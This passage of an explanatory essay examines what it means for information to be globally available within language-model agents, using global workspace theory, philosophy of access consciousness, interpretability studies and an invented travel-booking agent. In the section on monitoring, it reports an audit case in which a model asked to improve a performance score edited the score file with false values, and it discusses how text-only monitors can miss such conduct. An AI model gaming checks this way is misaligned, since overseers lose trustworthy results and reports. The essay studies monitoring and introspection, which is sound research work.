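# How to tell whether information is globally available within an AI agent

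## Language agents, shared workspaces and the question of access

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, taking in information, acting on it and using the result to continue. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Engineers add files that hold notes, programs that search or calculate, and often more copies of the model that work on parts of the task. A content is a specific piece of information, such as "the traveller lives in Lyon". It is globally available if many different consumers can use it as the task demands. A consumer is any process in the agent that could use the content, and the most important consumers are those that reason, choose actions and write reports.

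Plenty of the information in an agent is not globally available. A fact can sit in a file that no part of the agent opens, or one part can act on a fact while the rest proceed without it. Research on human consciousness introduced the idea that global availability is a distinct condition with testable effects, and researchers have recently begun to apply this idea to language models.

### How a transformer processes text

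Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they generate text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 96 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

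At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

updated vector = previous vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the current vector. Suppose a prompt contains "The traveller lives in Lyon" and, two hundred tokens later, "Departure airport:". A head that puts a large weight on the position of "Lyon" can carry information about the city to the position where the model has to name an airport. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using the vector that the attention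 heads have just updated.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions.

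That does not make everything in the stream available to the whole model, because each component reads the stream through a linear projection that picks up some directions and ignores others. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. One layer can therefore pass information to another in a part of the space that no other component reads. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

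Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result computed at layer 40 therefore cannot reach layer 10, at the same position or any later one, until the model has expressed it in a token and received that token as input.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process in one run. The model can use only the tokens it is given in that run and what training has fixed in its weights.

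### Building an agent around a model

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. An agent's code provides continuity from outside the model. It assembles a prompt, calls the model, searches the returned text for an action and its arguments, executes the action, stores the outcome and starts over. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

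Engineers attach various components to this loop. A scratchpad is text the agent writes for its own later use, including the chain of thought in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A memory store is a file or database that outlasts any single call, and its contents have no effect until a retrieval step copies them into a prompt. Tools are programs the agent can run, such as a search engine or a calculator, and a simple tool receives only the arguments the agent passes to it. A subagent is a model with its own assignment and context window. The supervisor is the model that assigns work to the subagents and tools and receives their results.

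In the scheme of Sumers and colleagues, working memory is the agent's central hub, a data structure that persists across model calls and holds current inputs, goals and intermediate results. But the code builds the prompt for each call from only a subset of working memory, so an agent can hold information there and still call the model with a prompt that contains no trace of it.

Designers who use subagents partition information deliberately. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent delegates to subagents that work in parallel. Each subagent searches within its own context window and condenses what it finds for the lead agent, which leaves some details out. Anthropic acknowledged that such systems were at the time a poor fit for tasks in which all agents must share the same context.

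*Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, uses the same scheme to describe an agent as an arrangement of control loops, stored state and interfaces to the outside world. If that is right, any question about whether the agent has a piece of information needs to specify which loop, which store and which step.

### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars addressed a similar question about the brain when he proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In his theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation from one another. Most of what they do never becomes conscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it so that any of the processors can read it and act on it. The workspace holds little at a time, and pieces of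 information compete to enter it.

Baars was inspired partly by blackboard systems, an early artificial intelligence design in which independent programs share information through a common store. One program posts a partial result, and any other program that can use it picks it up, even though neither was written with the other in mind. Soar, a cognitive architecture from the 1980s that Sumers and colleagues use as a precedent for language agents, works similarly. It holds perceptions, goals and intermediate results in a working memory, and rules apply when their conditions match what is there.

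Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later gave the theory a neuronal form. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) restate it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describing a network of neurons with long-range connections that amplifies a selected representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. These neurons are densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The broadcast reaches the processors involved in speech, and Dehaene and Naccache use this to explain why people can report what they are conscious of and why experimenters rely so heavily on such reports. In 2017 Dehaene and two other colleagues turned the theory into two requirements for machines, global availability and self-monitoring. Self-monitoring is a system's capacity to gather information about itself and include it in its reasoning.

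Global workspace theory remains contested as an account of the brain. Its supporters agreed on a joint set of experiments with supporters of a rival, integrated information theory, and the first results, announced in 2023, went against several of the workspace theory's predictions. This dispute matters less for AI agents, because we can ask whether information in a piece of software reaches many processes that use it, regardless of how the human cortex works.

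"Conscious" also needs a qualification here. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A content is access conscious when it is ready for use in reasoning and in guiding speech and action, while phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. What follows concerns only access, and an agent could have it in full without this settling whether the agent has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache would disagree, since they hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entry into the workspace. The tests for access are the same whether or not they are right.

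Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that a small set of internal representations in Anthropic's Claude does much of what global workspace theory ascribes to a workspace. They also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and that the broadcast they observe takes place in a single pass through the layers, without the brain's recurrent loops.

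### A travel agent and a note about Lyon

The example from here on is an invented agent that books trips. It has a supervisor, a flight subagent, an email-writing subagent, a budget tool and a notes file, which contains the line "The traveller lives in Lyon." A user asks the agent to arrange a week in New York in May, total the costs and email the itinerary to the traveller. The traveller's home city affects four things in this task.

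| Part of the agent | What the city settles | Likely result if the content does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Flight subagent | The departure airport | A search from some default airport, such as Paris |
| Budget tool | The currency of the totals | Totals in dollars instead of euros |
| Email writer | The language of the email | An email in English instead of French |
| Supervisor | The answer to "where does the traveller live?" | "I have no home address on record", or a guess |

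Now suppose that only the flight subagent has permission to search the notes file. The supervisor sends it the dates and the destination. The subagent searches the notes for a departure airport, retrieves the line about Lyon and finds a good flight from there. It returns the flight number, times and price. The supervisor passes the price to the budget tool without naming a currency, so the tool defaults to dollars. The email writer receives the itinerary and writes in English. When the user asks where the traveller lives, the supervisor answers that it has no record of it. The content was in the agent throughout and determined the trip's most expensive decision, but it reached only one of the four consumers.

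The opposite failure is also possible. The agent's code might paste the notes file into every prompt the supervisor receives, while the supervisor leaves the city out of its instructions to the others. The agent would then correctly answer "Lyon" when the user asks where the traveller lives, but book a flight from Paris. Someone who tested the agent only by questioning it would wrongly conclude that the information was globally available.

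Copying the note into every prompt would get the information to every model in both versions, but it would not guarantee that each model uses it. The email writer might have the line about Lyon in its context window and still write in English, because everything else in the prompt is in English. The same kind of division exists within a single model. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named the language as French when asked but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Some processes in the model used the edited representation, but the one that continued the passage did not.

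### What depends on the answer

The most ordinary reason to care whether information is globally available is debugging. The same English email to a traveller in Lyon might mean that the retrieval step never ran, that the supervisor left the city out of its instructions, or that the email writer's model had the city in its prompt but didn't use it. Each fault needs a different fix, and rewriting the email writer's instructions won't help if the note was never retrieved from the file.

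Self-reports are another reason. People who supervise agents often ask them what they did and why, but the process that writes the answer can use only the information that has reached it. In the run where only the flight subagent had read the note, a user who asked the supervisor why the flight left from Lyon might well get a fluent explanation, perhaps about fares, that had no connection to the note. Something similar happens within single models. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic's researchers in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the computation it had used.

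Companies that deploy agents try to catch misconduct by reading what the agents write, including their scratchpads, but this works only to the extent that the relevant contents reach the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model instead edited the score file. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in a readout of its internal activations from the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the activation directions a model is disposed to put into words. Anthropic considers the method incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that a single token can express. Still, the case gives some reason to think that a monitor that reads only the text will miss things, and how much it misses depends on which contents are available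 to the processes that produce the text.

Some researchers assess AI systems by checking them for indicators, properties that a given theory treats as evidence of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache refer to a list that Butlin and colleagues published in 2026 and judge that Claude shows many of the ingredients. For workspace theory the central property is global availability, which an assessor can overestimate or underestimate. A shared file that every subagent could open looks like a workspace on a diagram, even if only one of them ever opens it. Conversely, a model that cannot answer a question about the traveller's home may be able to message another subagent that has just booked a flight from there.

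## What it means for information to be globally available

Philosophers and neuroscientists have defined global availability several times, usually when arguing about consciousness. Their definitions largely overlap, but they differ on cases that rarely come up in discussions of the brain and are common in agents, such as a note that every part of the agent could open but none has opened.

### Four definitions

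In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), Block counts a mental state as access-conscious if having it makes its content poised for use as a premise in reasoning, in the rational control of action, and in the rational control of speech. By "poised" he means ready and waiting. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes this to be a disposition to do something in a certain way. On that reading, content can be poised before anything uses it, but a remote possibility of use is not enough.

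Block holds that the three conditions are together sufficient but not all necessary. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he adds that report is often the best practical guide. Whether a content is accessible depends on what a representation of it does in the system as a whole, and this can change over time.

In *Availability* (1997), a commentary on Block's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a modified notion, direct availability for global control. A content qualifies if it is directly available for guiding a wide range of behaviours, especially deliberate ones. Chalmers modified the notion because he wanted a functional property that always accompanies experience. His version gives rationality less weight, since impaired reasoning probably does not diminish experience, and treats report as a heuristic.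 The word "direct" excludes contents that a person could retrieve with some work but is not conscious of. The content must be accessible, but it need not have been used yet.

Block and Chalmers discuss an experiment in which George Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of three, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they saw all or most of the letters, but they could name only about half. If a tone immediately afterwards told them which row to report, they could usually name every letter in that row, whichever it was, but then hardly any others. Block concludes that he lacks access to all the letters together. Chalmers replies that each letter was available until reporting some of them destroyed the availability of the rest. Both can be right, because contents can be available one at a time without being available together.

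In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares consciousness to fame, or to political clout. On his view, a content becomes conscious by gaining influence over what other processes do next, and it does not have to move to a special place in the brain or change its format. Dennett denies that a disposition to have this influence is enough. He imagines Jim, a first-time novelist with a magazine cover and a television appearance already arranged, whose publicity vanishes when an earthquake destroys San Francisco. Everything that normally suffices for fame was in place, but Jim is not famous. In the same way, a content that could have influenced many processes but did not was only potentially conscious.

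Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, call global availability C1. A driver who notices the fuel light can recall it, act on it and speak about it. The car is not aware of the light in this sense. They distinguish C1 from self-monitoring, which they call C2. They also tie C1 to the workspace theory's account of the mechanism, in which representations compete for entry to the workspace. Someone could accept recall, action and speech as the marks of availability and still reject the claim that representations compete.

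Suppose the line about Lyon is in the supervisor's prompt, but nothing in the task has depended on it yet. Chalmers would count the city as available if the supervisor could use it directly. Dennett would say it has only the potential for fame. Chalmers's choice seems more useful for agents, because an engineer wants to know what the agent would do with the city on the next request. But Dennett is right about the evidence, because the city's actual influence on what happens next shows that the disposition exists.

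### A ladder of conditions

Several weaker conditions are easy to mistake for global availability. The table arranges them from weakest to strongest, using variants of the travel agent.

| Condition | A case that meets it | Why the case fails the next condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The only copy of the note is in an encrypted backup, and someone has deleted the key | No observer can recover the city |
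| Decodable | The notes file is plain text, but no part of the agent opens it | No consumer's output depends on the city |
| Used by one consumer | The flight subagent reads the note and books from Lyon | The budget tool, email writer and supervisor work without it |
| Used by many | Fixed code puts the right airport, currency and language into three separate requests | A new job, such as booking a taxi to the airport, has no such route to the city |
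| Usable by any consumer the task calls on | Every model has the city and uses it when it matters, but a privacy filter removes home addresses from replies | The agent cannot state the city when a user asks |
| Reportable | The same agent without the filter | |

Whether something is decodable depends on the observer's method as well as on the system. An observer might fail to find the city in a model's activations with one method and find it with a better one, even though the model hasn't changed. Decodability also doesn't show that anything uses the content. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained small networks whose modules communicate through a shared workspace. In one of these networks, the workspace broadcast messages, but the answers hardly depended on them.

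Human perception can use information without making it widely available. In the priming experiments that Dehaene and colleagues review, people process the written word "four" more efficiently after a digit "4" that they did not notice and cannot reliably identify. Similarly, language models keep count of the characters in a line to help predict where it will end. According to Dehaene and Naccache, this count normally stays out of the J-space, the set of internal representations that Claude is disposed to put into words, but enters it when a task explicitly requires the count. A change of task can therefore make information more widely available.

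In a working product, it is easy to overlook the difference between information that many parts use and information that can be used for whatever a task requires. Three fixed connections can work perfectly on every job the designer had in mind but fail on the first job that needs the city for a fourth purpose. Definitions of availability therefore tend to include a term like "flexible" or "wide range".

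The highest conditions are also less neatly ordered than the table suggests. The process that writes replies is a consumer too, so the fifth condition must be read as covering reasoning and action, separately from report. Information can also be reportable without meeting the lower conditions, as in the earlier case of a supervisor that could answer "Lyon" while the flight left from Paris.

### Effect and breadth

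None of these four definitions comes with a number. The following notation is introduced here to give them one. Take a content and swap it for another of the same kind, leaving everything else unchanged. For each consumer *k*:

effect(*k*) = probability that *k*'s output fits the new content with the swap − the same probability without the swap

breadth = number of consumers whose effect exceeds a stated threshold ÷ number of consumers tested

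Suppose someone changes the traveller's home city in the notes file from Lyon to Manchester, using the version of the agent where only the flight subagent can search that file. They run the task 100 times with each city. The results below are invented.

| Consumer | Output that fits Manchester | With the swap | Without the swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight subagent | Departure from Manchester | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
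| Budget tool | Totals in pounds | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Email writer | Email in English | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Supervisor | "Manchester", when asked | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one consumer out of four passes, so the breadth is 0.25. The email writer writes in English 97% of the time after the swap, but it does so for a traveller from Lyon as well, so without the subtraction it would wrongly appear to pass. The supervisor's 0.12 might come from runs in which it guesses the city from the flight number. A threshold of 0.1 would count the supervisor and double the breadth to 0.5, so a breadth figure means little without its threshold.

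The list of consumers matters just as much, and it should include only those whose output ought to depend on the content. Adding an unrelated tool, such as one that checks the weather in New York, would lower the breadth without revealing anything about the agent. Breadth covers only the jobs in the test, so a breadth of 1 shows only that many consumers use the content. To get evidence that any consumer could use it, we would need to test new jobs, preferably ones for which the designer built no route.

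A high effect does not show how much work the consumer did. If the supervisor tells the email writer to write in English, the email's language will change with the city, just as it would if the email writer received "Manchester" and worked out the language itself. He and Wu call the first arrangement relay and the second recombination, and show that accuracy can be the same under both.

A low effect also doesn't always mean that the consumer lacks the content. Dehaene and Naccache note that after the Spanish-to-French swap inside Claude, the model also gave the French word for "hello" and named the franc as the pre-euro currency. The process that kept writing in Spanish must have drawn on something other than the representation the researchers edited, so a swap measures dependence only on the edited copy.

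### Blindsight and super-blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people with a blind region in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing". But some of them have a condition called blindsight. When pressed to guess between a few alternatives, they reliably identify where something was, whether it moved, or whether a line was vertical or horizontal. They can also shape a hand correctly to grasp an object that they say they cannot see.

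At least two processes use the visual information, one that produces the patient's guesses and one that shapes his hand. Block still denies that the patient has access to it, because he cannot use "there is an X" as a premise until he has heard his own guess and believed it, and he does not act on the information unprompted. The standard example is a thirsty patient who does not reach for a glass of water in his blind region. Block admits that the example is not quite realistic, since patients seem to perceive shapes there too poorly to pick out a glass. He also says that access comes in degrees and kinds, and that he chose a notion that excludes the guesses because his argument needed one.

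The guesses suggest that multiple-choice questions can mislead people who test agents. An agent that picks "Lyon" over "Manchester" when offered both may never use the city otherwise. The effect would be large for that question and close to zero for the rest of the agent's work.

*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments with a blindsight patient known as GY. He responded faster and more accurately to a target in his blind region if an arrow that he could see had pointed to it, but he still said he could not see the target. One process can thus direct another towards information without gaining access to that information itself, much as a supervisor can tell a subagent which file to search without learning what the file contains.

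Block then imagines a super-blindsighter, a patient who has learned to prompt himself without an experimenter. Facts about the blind region come to his mind, and he says he knows there is a horizontal line there, although he does not see it. Block counts this content as access-conscious, which seems right for questions of availability, because the patient can reason from the fact, act on it and mention it, whatever his experience is like. In agents, the closest parallels to the prompted and self-prompting patients are a subagent that opens the notes only when instructed and one that opens them whenever a job depends on the traveller's home.

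Block says in a footnote that he does not want to count a state as access-conscious if it makes its content usable only by causing a second state with the same content. But the super-blindsighter's visual information seems to reach his reasoning in this way, by causing a thought, and Block declines to analyse the relation further. With agents, it is simpler to ask whether the content is usable at a particular step. The line in the notes file causes a line in a prompt, and the model that receives the prompt can use the city from that step on, so it makes no practical difference which of the two lines we count as making it usable.

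### Unread databases, look-ups and inferences

Suppose every part of the travel agent has permission to search the notes file and the search function works, but no part ever calls it. The city is then retrievable, but it isn't globally available under any of the four definitions. It fails Block's condition because it is not on the verge of use, and Chalmers's condition of directness because reaching it takes work. It fails the other two because it has no influence on anything and nothing has selected it for sharing.

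An email writer that searches the notes at the start of every job is a harder case. Its output can depend on the city only after the search. Chalmers's word "directly" suggests drawing the line there, though he does not specify how much work is too much, and people also need a moment to recall a familiar name. The line is easier to draw in software than in a brain because a search is a separate event that usually leaves a record, and it can fail, return the wrong note or never happen. For a single step, the city becomes available once the search returns it. Over the whole job, it may still be fair to call the city reliably retrievable.

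Inference raises the same problem. In the run where the supervisor receives only a flight number, times and a price, anyone with a timetable could use the flight number to look up the departure city. That does not make the city available to the supervisor, just as reading a puzzle does not make its solution available to the reader. Even an inference in progress may not be enough. Block points out that the solution to a hard problem can pop into someone's mind after reasoning whose intermediate stages the person could neither report nor act on.

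Some inferences are so short that it stops being useful to distinguish information that was already available from information the model had to derive. For example, a model with "Lyon" in its prompt may write a price in euros without any visible intermediate step. Whether the currency was available before the model derived it probably makes no practical difference. One can test whether changing the city changes the currency.

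### Is everything in the context window available?

The context window is the hardest case for these definitions. Attention heads can attend to any earlier position in the window, so a model can reach the line about Lyon without searching, even if it is many pages back. If a content is globally available whenever consumers could use it directly, everything in the window appears to be globally available. The triviality objection is that an engineer could then make any fact globally available by pasting it into every prompt, and testing for availability would only require reading the prompts.

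Chalmers's notion of availability gives some support to the objection that an unused line in a prompt is still globally available. Block describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Chalmers finds it reasonable to say that the noise was directly available all along and that the person did not access it. The same could be said of a line in a prompt that the agent does not use.

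The 2006 taxonomy of Dehaene and colleagues offers a reply, because it separates being accessible from being accessed. They divide the processing of a stimulus into three kinds:

- In subliminal processing the stimulus is too weak or too brief to set off large-scale activity in the brain. It remains inaccessible even if the person attends to it.
- In preconscious processing the stimulus is strong enough, but attention is elsewhere. It stays in a temporary store, and the person could quickly report it if attention turned to it.
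- In conscious processing the stimulus has both strength and attention. The person can keep it in mind, report it and use it to guide intentional action.

There is good evidence for the middle category. In the attentional blink, people busy with one stimulus miss a second one that they would normally see. One study found that a missed word produced nearly the same electrical response in the occipital and temporal regions as a seen word for up to about 180 milliseconds. In other experiments, people failed to notice an image that stayed at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. *Levels of processing during non-conscious perception*, a review of experiments with masked stimuli, reaches the same general conclusion that strong activation is not enough for conscious access.

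An unused line in a prompt resembles a preconscious stimulus. The model can read it and would use it given the right cue, but the line may have no effect at the current step. A transformer's attention head gives significant weight to an earlier position only if the key vector there matches the query vector at the current position. A head's ability to attend to a line therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use that line on a particular prompt.

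The analogy does not extend to duration. The human preconscious store lasts a few hundred milliseconds, but a line in a prompt can remain in this intermediate condition for an entire job if the agent's code keeps it there. The human store also exists partly because the human workspace can hold so little at once, and whether models have a comparable limit depends on their architecture.

The objection depends on an ambiguity in "could". In one sense, a consumer could use the city if some prompt would get it to, which is true of nearly everything in the window. In the other, the consumer would use the city as soon as its job depended on it, without a reminder or a search. Suppose the email writer has the line about Lyon in its prompt and writes in English. The user adds "remember where the traveller lives", and the next email is in French. The city was retrievable before the reminder, but it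 was not available to the email writer in the second sense. The part of Chalmers's view worth keeping is that an unused line can still be available, if no job has depended on it yet and the model would use it when one did.

This also affects how to test for availability, because any question that mentions the traveller's home reminds the agent of it. A better test gives the agent a task that depends on the home city without mentioning it.

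### How many consumers, and whether report is one of them

No one has proposed a minimum number of consumers. Block's 1995 definition lists three uses. Hill writes in *Perceptual Consciousness* (2022) that Block has since broadened it to availability for a wide range of higher cognitive processes, including problem solving, planning and forming memories of events. Chalmers refers to a wide range of behaviours. To test whether a message works as a global broadcast, He and Wu deliver it to three receivers with different knowledge and check that each one combines it correctly with what it knows.

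The variety of consumers probably matters more than their number. If ten flight subagents can all use the city, the count is high, but it shows only that the agent can book flights from Lyon. The breadth measure misses this because it weighs every consumer equally. It makes sense to report which kinds of consumer passed, and to call the information "global" only if they include some that reason and some that choose actions. Requiring every component to have the content would be too strict. Attention heads read only narrow parts of the residual stream, so no content in a transformer is likely to meet that standard.

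Most of these writers treat report as evidence of global availability, not as a requirement for it. Block does so to allow for chimpanzees, which can't report verbally. Dennett calls later reportability the badge of fame but acknowledges that contents without it can leave traceable effects. The 2017 definition of C1 mentions both verbal and nonverbal report. Unlike chimpanzees, nearly all language agents can answer questions. If such an agent cannot state a content, something has kept that content from report, one of its most important consumers, and the cause is worth finding. Sometimes the cause is harmless, like the privacy filter in the table. An agent with that filter lacks global availability in the full sense, which includes report, but it can still use the city in all its reasoning and action.

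### Whether availability comes in degrees

Block describes access as poor in real blindsight patients, medium-quality in his imagined super-blindsighter and high-quality in ordinary sight. Dehaene and his co-authors draw a sharper line in their 2006 taxonomy, where subliminal states form a continuum but the transition from preconscious to conscious is abrupt. Dehaene and Naccache put it slightly differently twenty years later, saying that a content is either in the workspace or not, but can be more or less intense once it is there.

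These positions conflict less than they seem to. The sharp line is part of a theory about how contents enter the brain's workspace. Whether or not that theory is true, availability as measured by use can vary, because a content can reach two consumers or ten and can change their output rarely or every time. Effect and breadth are therefore both graded, and whoever measures them chooses any threshold.

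Averaging over runs can still hide an abrupt transition, so it is necessary to look at the individual runs. An email writer with an average effect of 0.5 might write entirely in the right language in half its runs and ignore the city in the rest, which would mean it has the information about the city only some of the time. It might also open every email with a greeting in the right language and continue in English, if the scorer gives half marks for that. In that case, it always has the information but uses it poorly.

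## What a verbal report can show

Experiments on human consciousness rely heavily on asking people what they noticed. In a typical design, the experimenter shows the same faint word many times, asks each time whether the person saw it, and compares the "yes" trials with the "no" trials. Because the word is always the same, it cannot explain any difference between them. Researchers trust these reports partly because people who say they saw a word can usually also remember it and act on it, as workspace theory predicts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) also starts from verbal report. It first searches for representations that Claude can put into words, then tests whether they have the other properties of a workspace.

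A language model's reports are weaker evidence than a person's. Its training text is full of people describing what they notice, intend and feel. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this "a playbook for acting like introspective agents". A model can use it to produce a fitting description even if nothing inside the model matches that description. People also learn from others how to describe what they see, but that learning doesn't tell them whether a word appeared on a particular trial. An experimenter testing a model has to make sure that it can't get the answer from its training text either.

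### Four routes to a correct answer

Suppose the travel agent's supervisor has booked a flight from Lyon, and the user asks, "Which city did you plan this trip from?" The supervisor answers "Lyon". Its model may have represented Lyon while choosing the flight, and the process writing the answer may read this representation. Most people who take the answer as evidence have roughly this explanation in mind, but the model could also produce the same answer in three other ways.

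The model might recompute the answer from the prompt. If the note about the traveller is still in the context window, the question directs attention heads to it, and the model would answer "Lyon" even if it had chosen the flight on price alone. An experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) suggests that models often look up information like this. The text described two entities, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one entity, its own colours were only marginally easier to decode than the other entity's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 sentences of filler. The models apparently retrieved a colour from the original sentence when a question required it, instead of carrying it forward through the text.

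The model might instead infer the answer from its own earlier output. If a previous message lists a departure from LYS, the code for Lyon's airport, anyone who reads it can work out the city. Lindsey gives the example of a model that infers from its unusual earlier replies that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it into ignoring its safety training). He considers this ability useful but does not count it as introspection.

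An agent might also repeat what people usually say. Asked for a French traveller's departure city, it could guess "Paris" and often be right. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is accurate, but the model may give it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

### When the explanation does not match the process

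People also confabulate, which means they give plausible accounts of mental processes that did not take place, without realising that they have invented them. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the photograph they were given. Dehaene and Naccache cite this result alongside evidence that some visual illusions affect what people see and report but not necessarily how they move their hands. They conclude that human introspection is genuine but works mainly for slow, step-by-step computations.

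The best-known parallel in language models comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. Dehaene and Naccache cite this case as a likely parallel with human confabulation, though they caution that researchers have not yet documented it well enough.

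The model could report the sum but not the method that produced it. This does not settle whether a written chain of thought is more faithful than such an after-the-fact explanation.

### Reports about the agent itself

An agent needs self-monitoring, or C2, to reliably answer "Do you know where the traveller lives?", because the question is about the agent itself, whereas "Where does the traveller live?" is about the world. Dehaene and Naccache include in self-monitoring the ability to examine one's own states, judge whether those states are likely to achieve a goal, detect errors and distinguish what one knows from what one doesn't. The result may never appear in behaviour.

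Self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. An agent might use and state the traveller's city correctly without knowing how reliable that information is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a case study of how a model recognises whether it knows of a particular person or thing. The mechanism for recognition appeared to work separately from those that retrieved facts about the person or thing. Such a model could correctly claim to know something without having retrieved it.

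Dehaene and Naccache find only preliminary signs of self-monitoring in Claude. For example, words such as "damn" appear in its J-space after it is told to suppress a thought and fails. They note that these signs seem to depend on post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A model without self-monitoring can still have information available for reasoning and action. This matters for the experiments that follow because most of them ask the model about itself.

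### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, first published in October 2025, places a known concept in a model's activations and checks whether the model's report changes accordingly. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream just before the reply. He then subtracted the average over the same prompt with other words, which removes whatever the prompts have in common:

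concept vector = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

He added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a question:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

The experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer. A second model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and included a claim of detection before any mention of the injected word.

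Requiring the model to report an injected thought before it names the concept rules out reports inferred from its own output. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", called this odd, and reported an injected thought. It could have inferred the injection from the sentence it had just written.

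Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims in 100 trials. Weak injections typically went undetected, and strong ones made the model talk obsessively about the concept or produce garbled text.

To check whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. The number of yes answers did not increase. The vectors might also have made the model more likely to talk about a concept such as bread, and to claim a detection as a way of bringing it up. To test this, he used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had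 to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

The result depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes another experiment, which separates reading an earlier state from recomputing the answer. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the researcher replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If the researcher had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say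 the word. The visible text was the same in both cases, so a model that relied on the text alone should have called the word an accident just as often. Injecting the concept afterwards, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect.

The model also made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind, so only part of its answer depended on an internal state.

### Noticing an injection without identifying it

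In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the most extensive replication, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at many layers and strengths. The detection and naming rates below are ranges across layers and exclude incoherent answers.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False detections without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
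| Detected an injection | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they mostly named common, concrete things. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detected that something was unusual without having access to what it was. On this account, a model eventually names the right concept because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Three further experiments support this:

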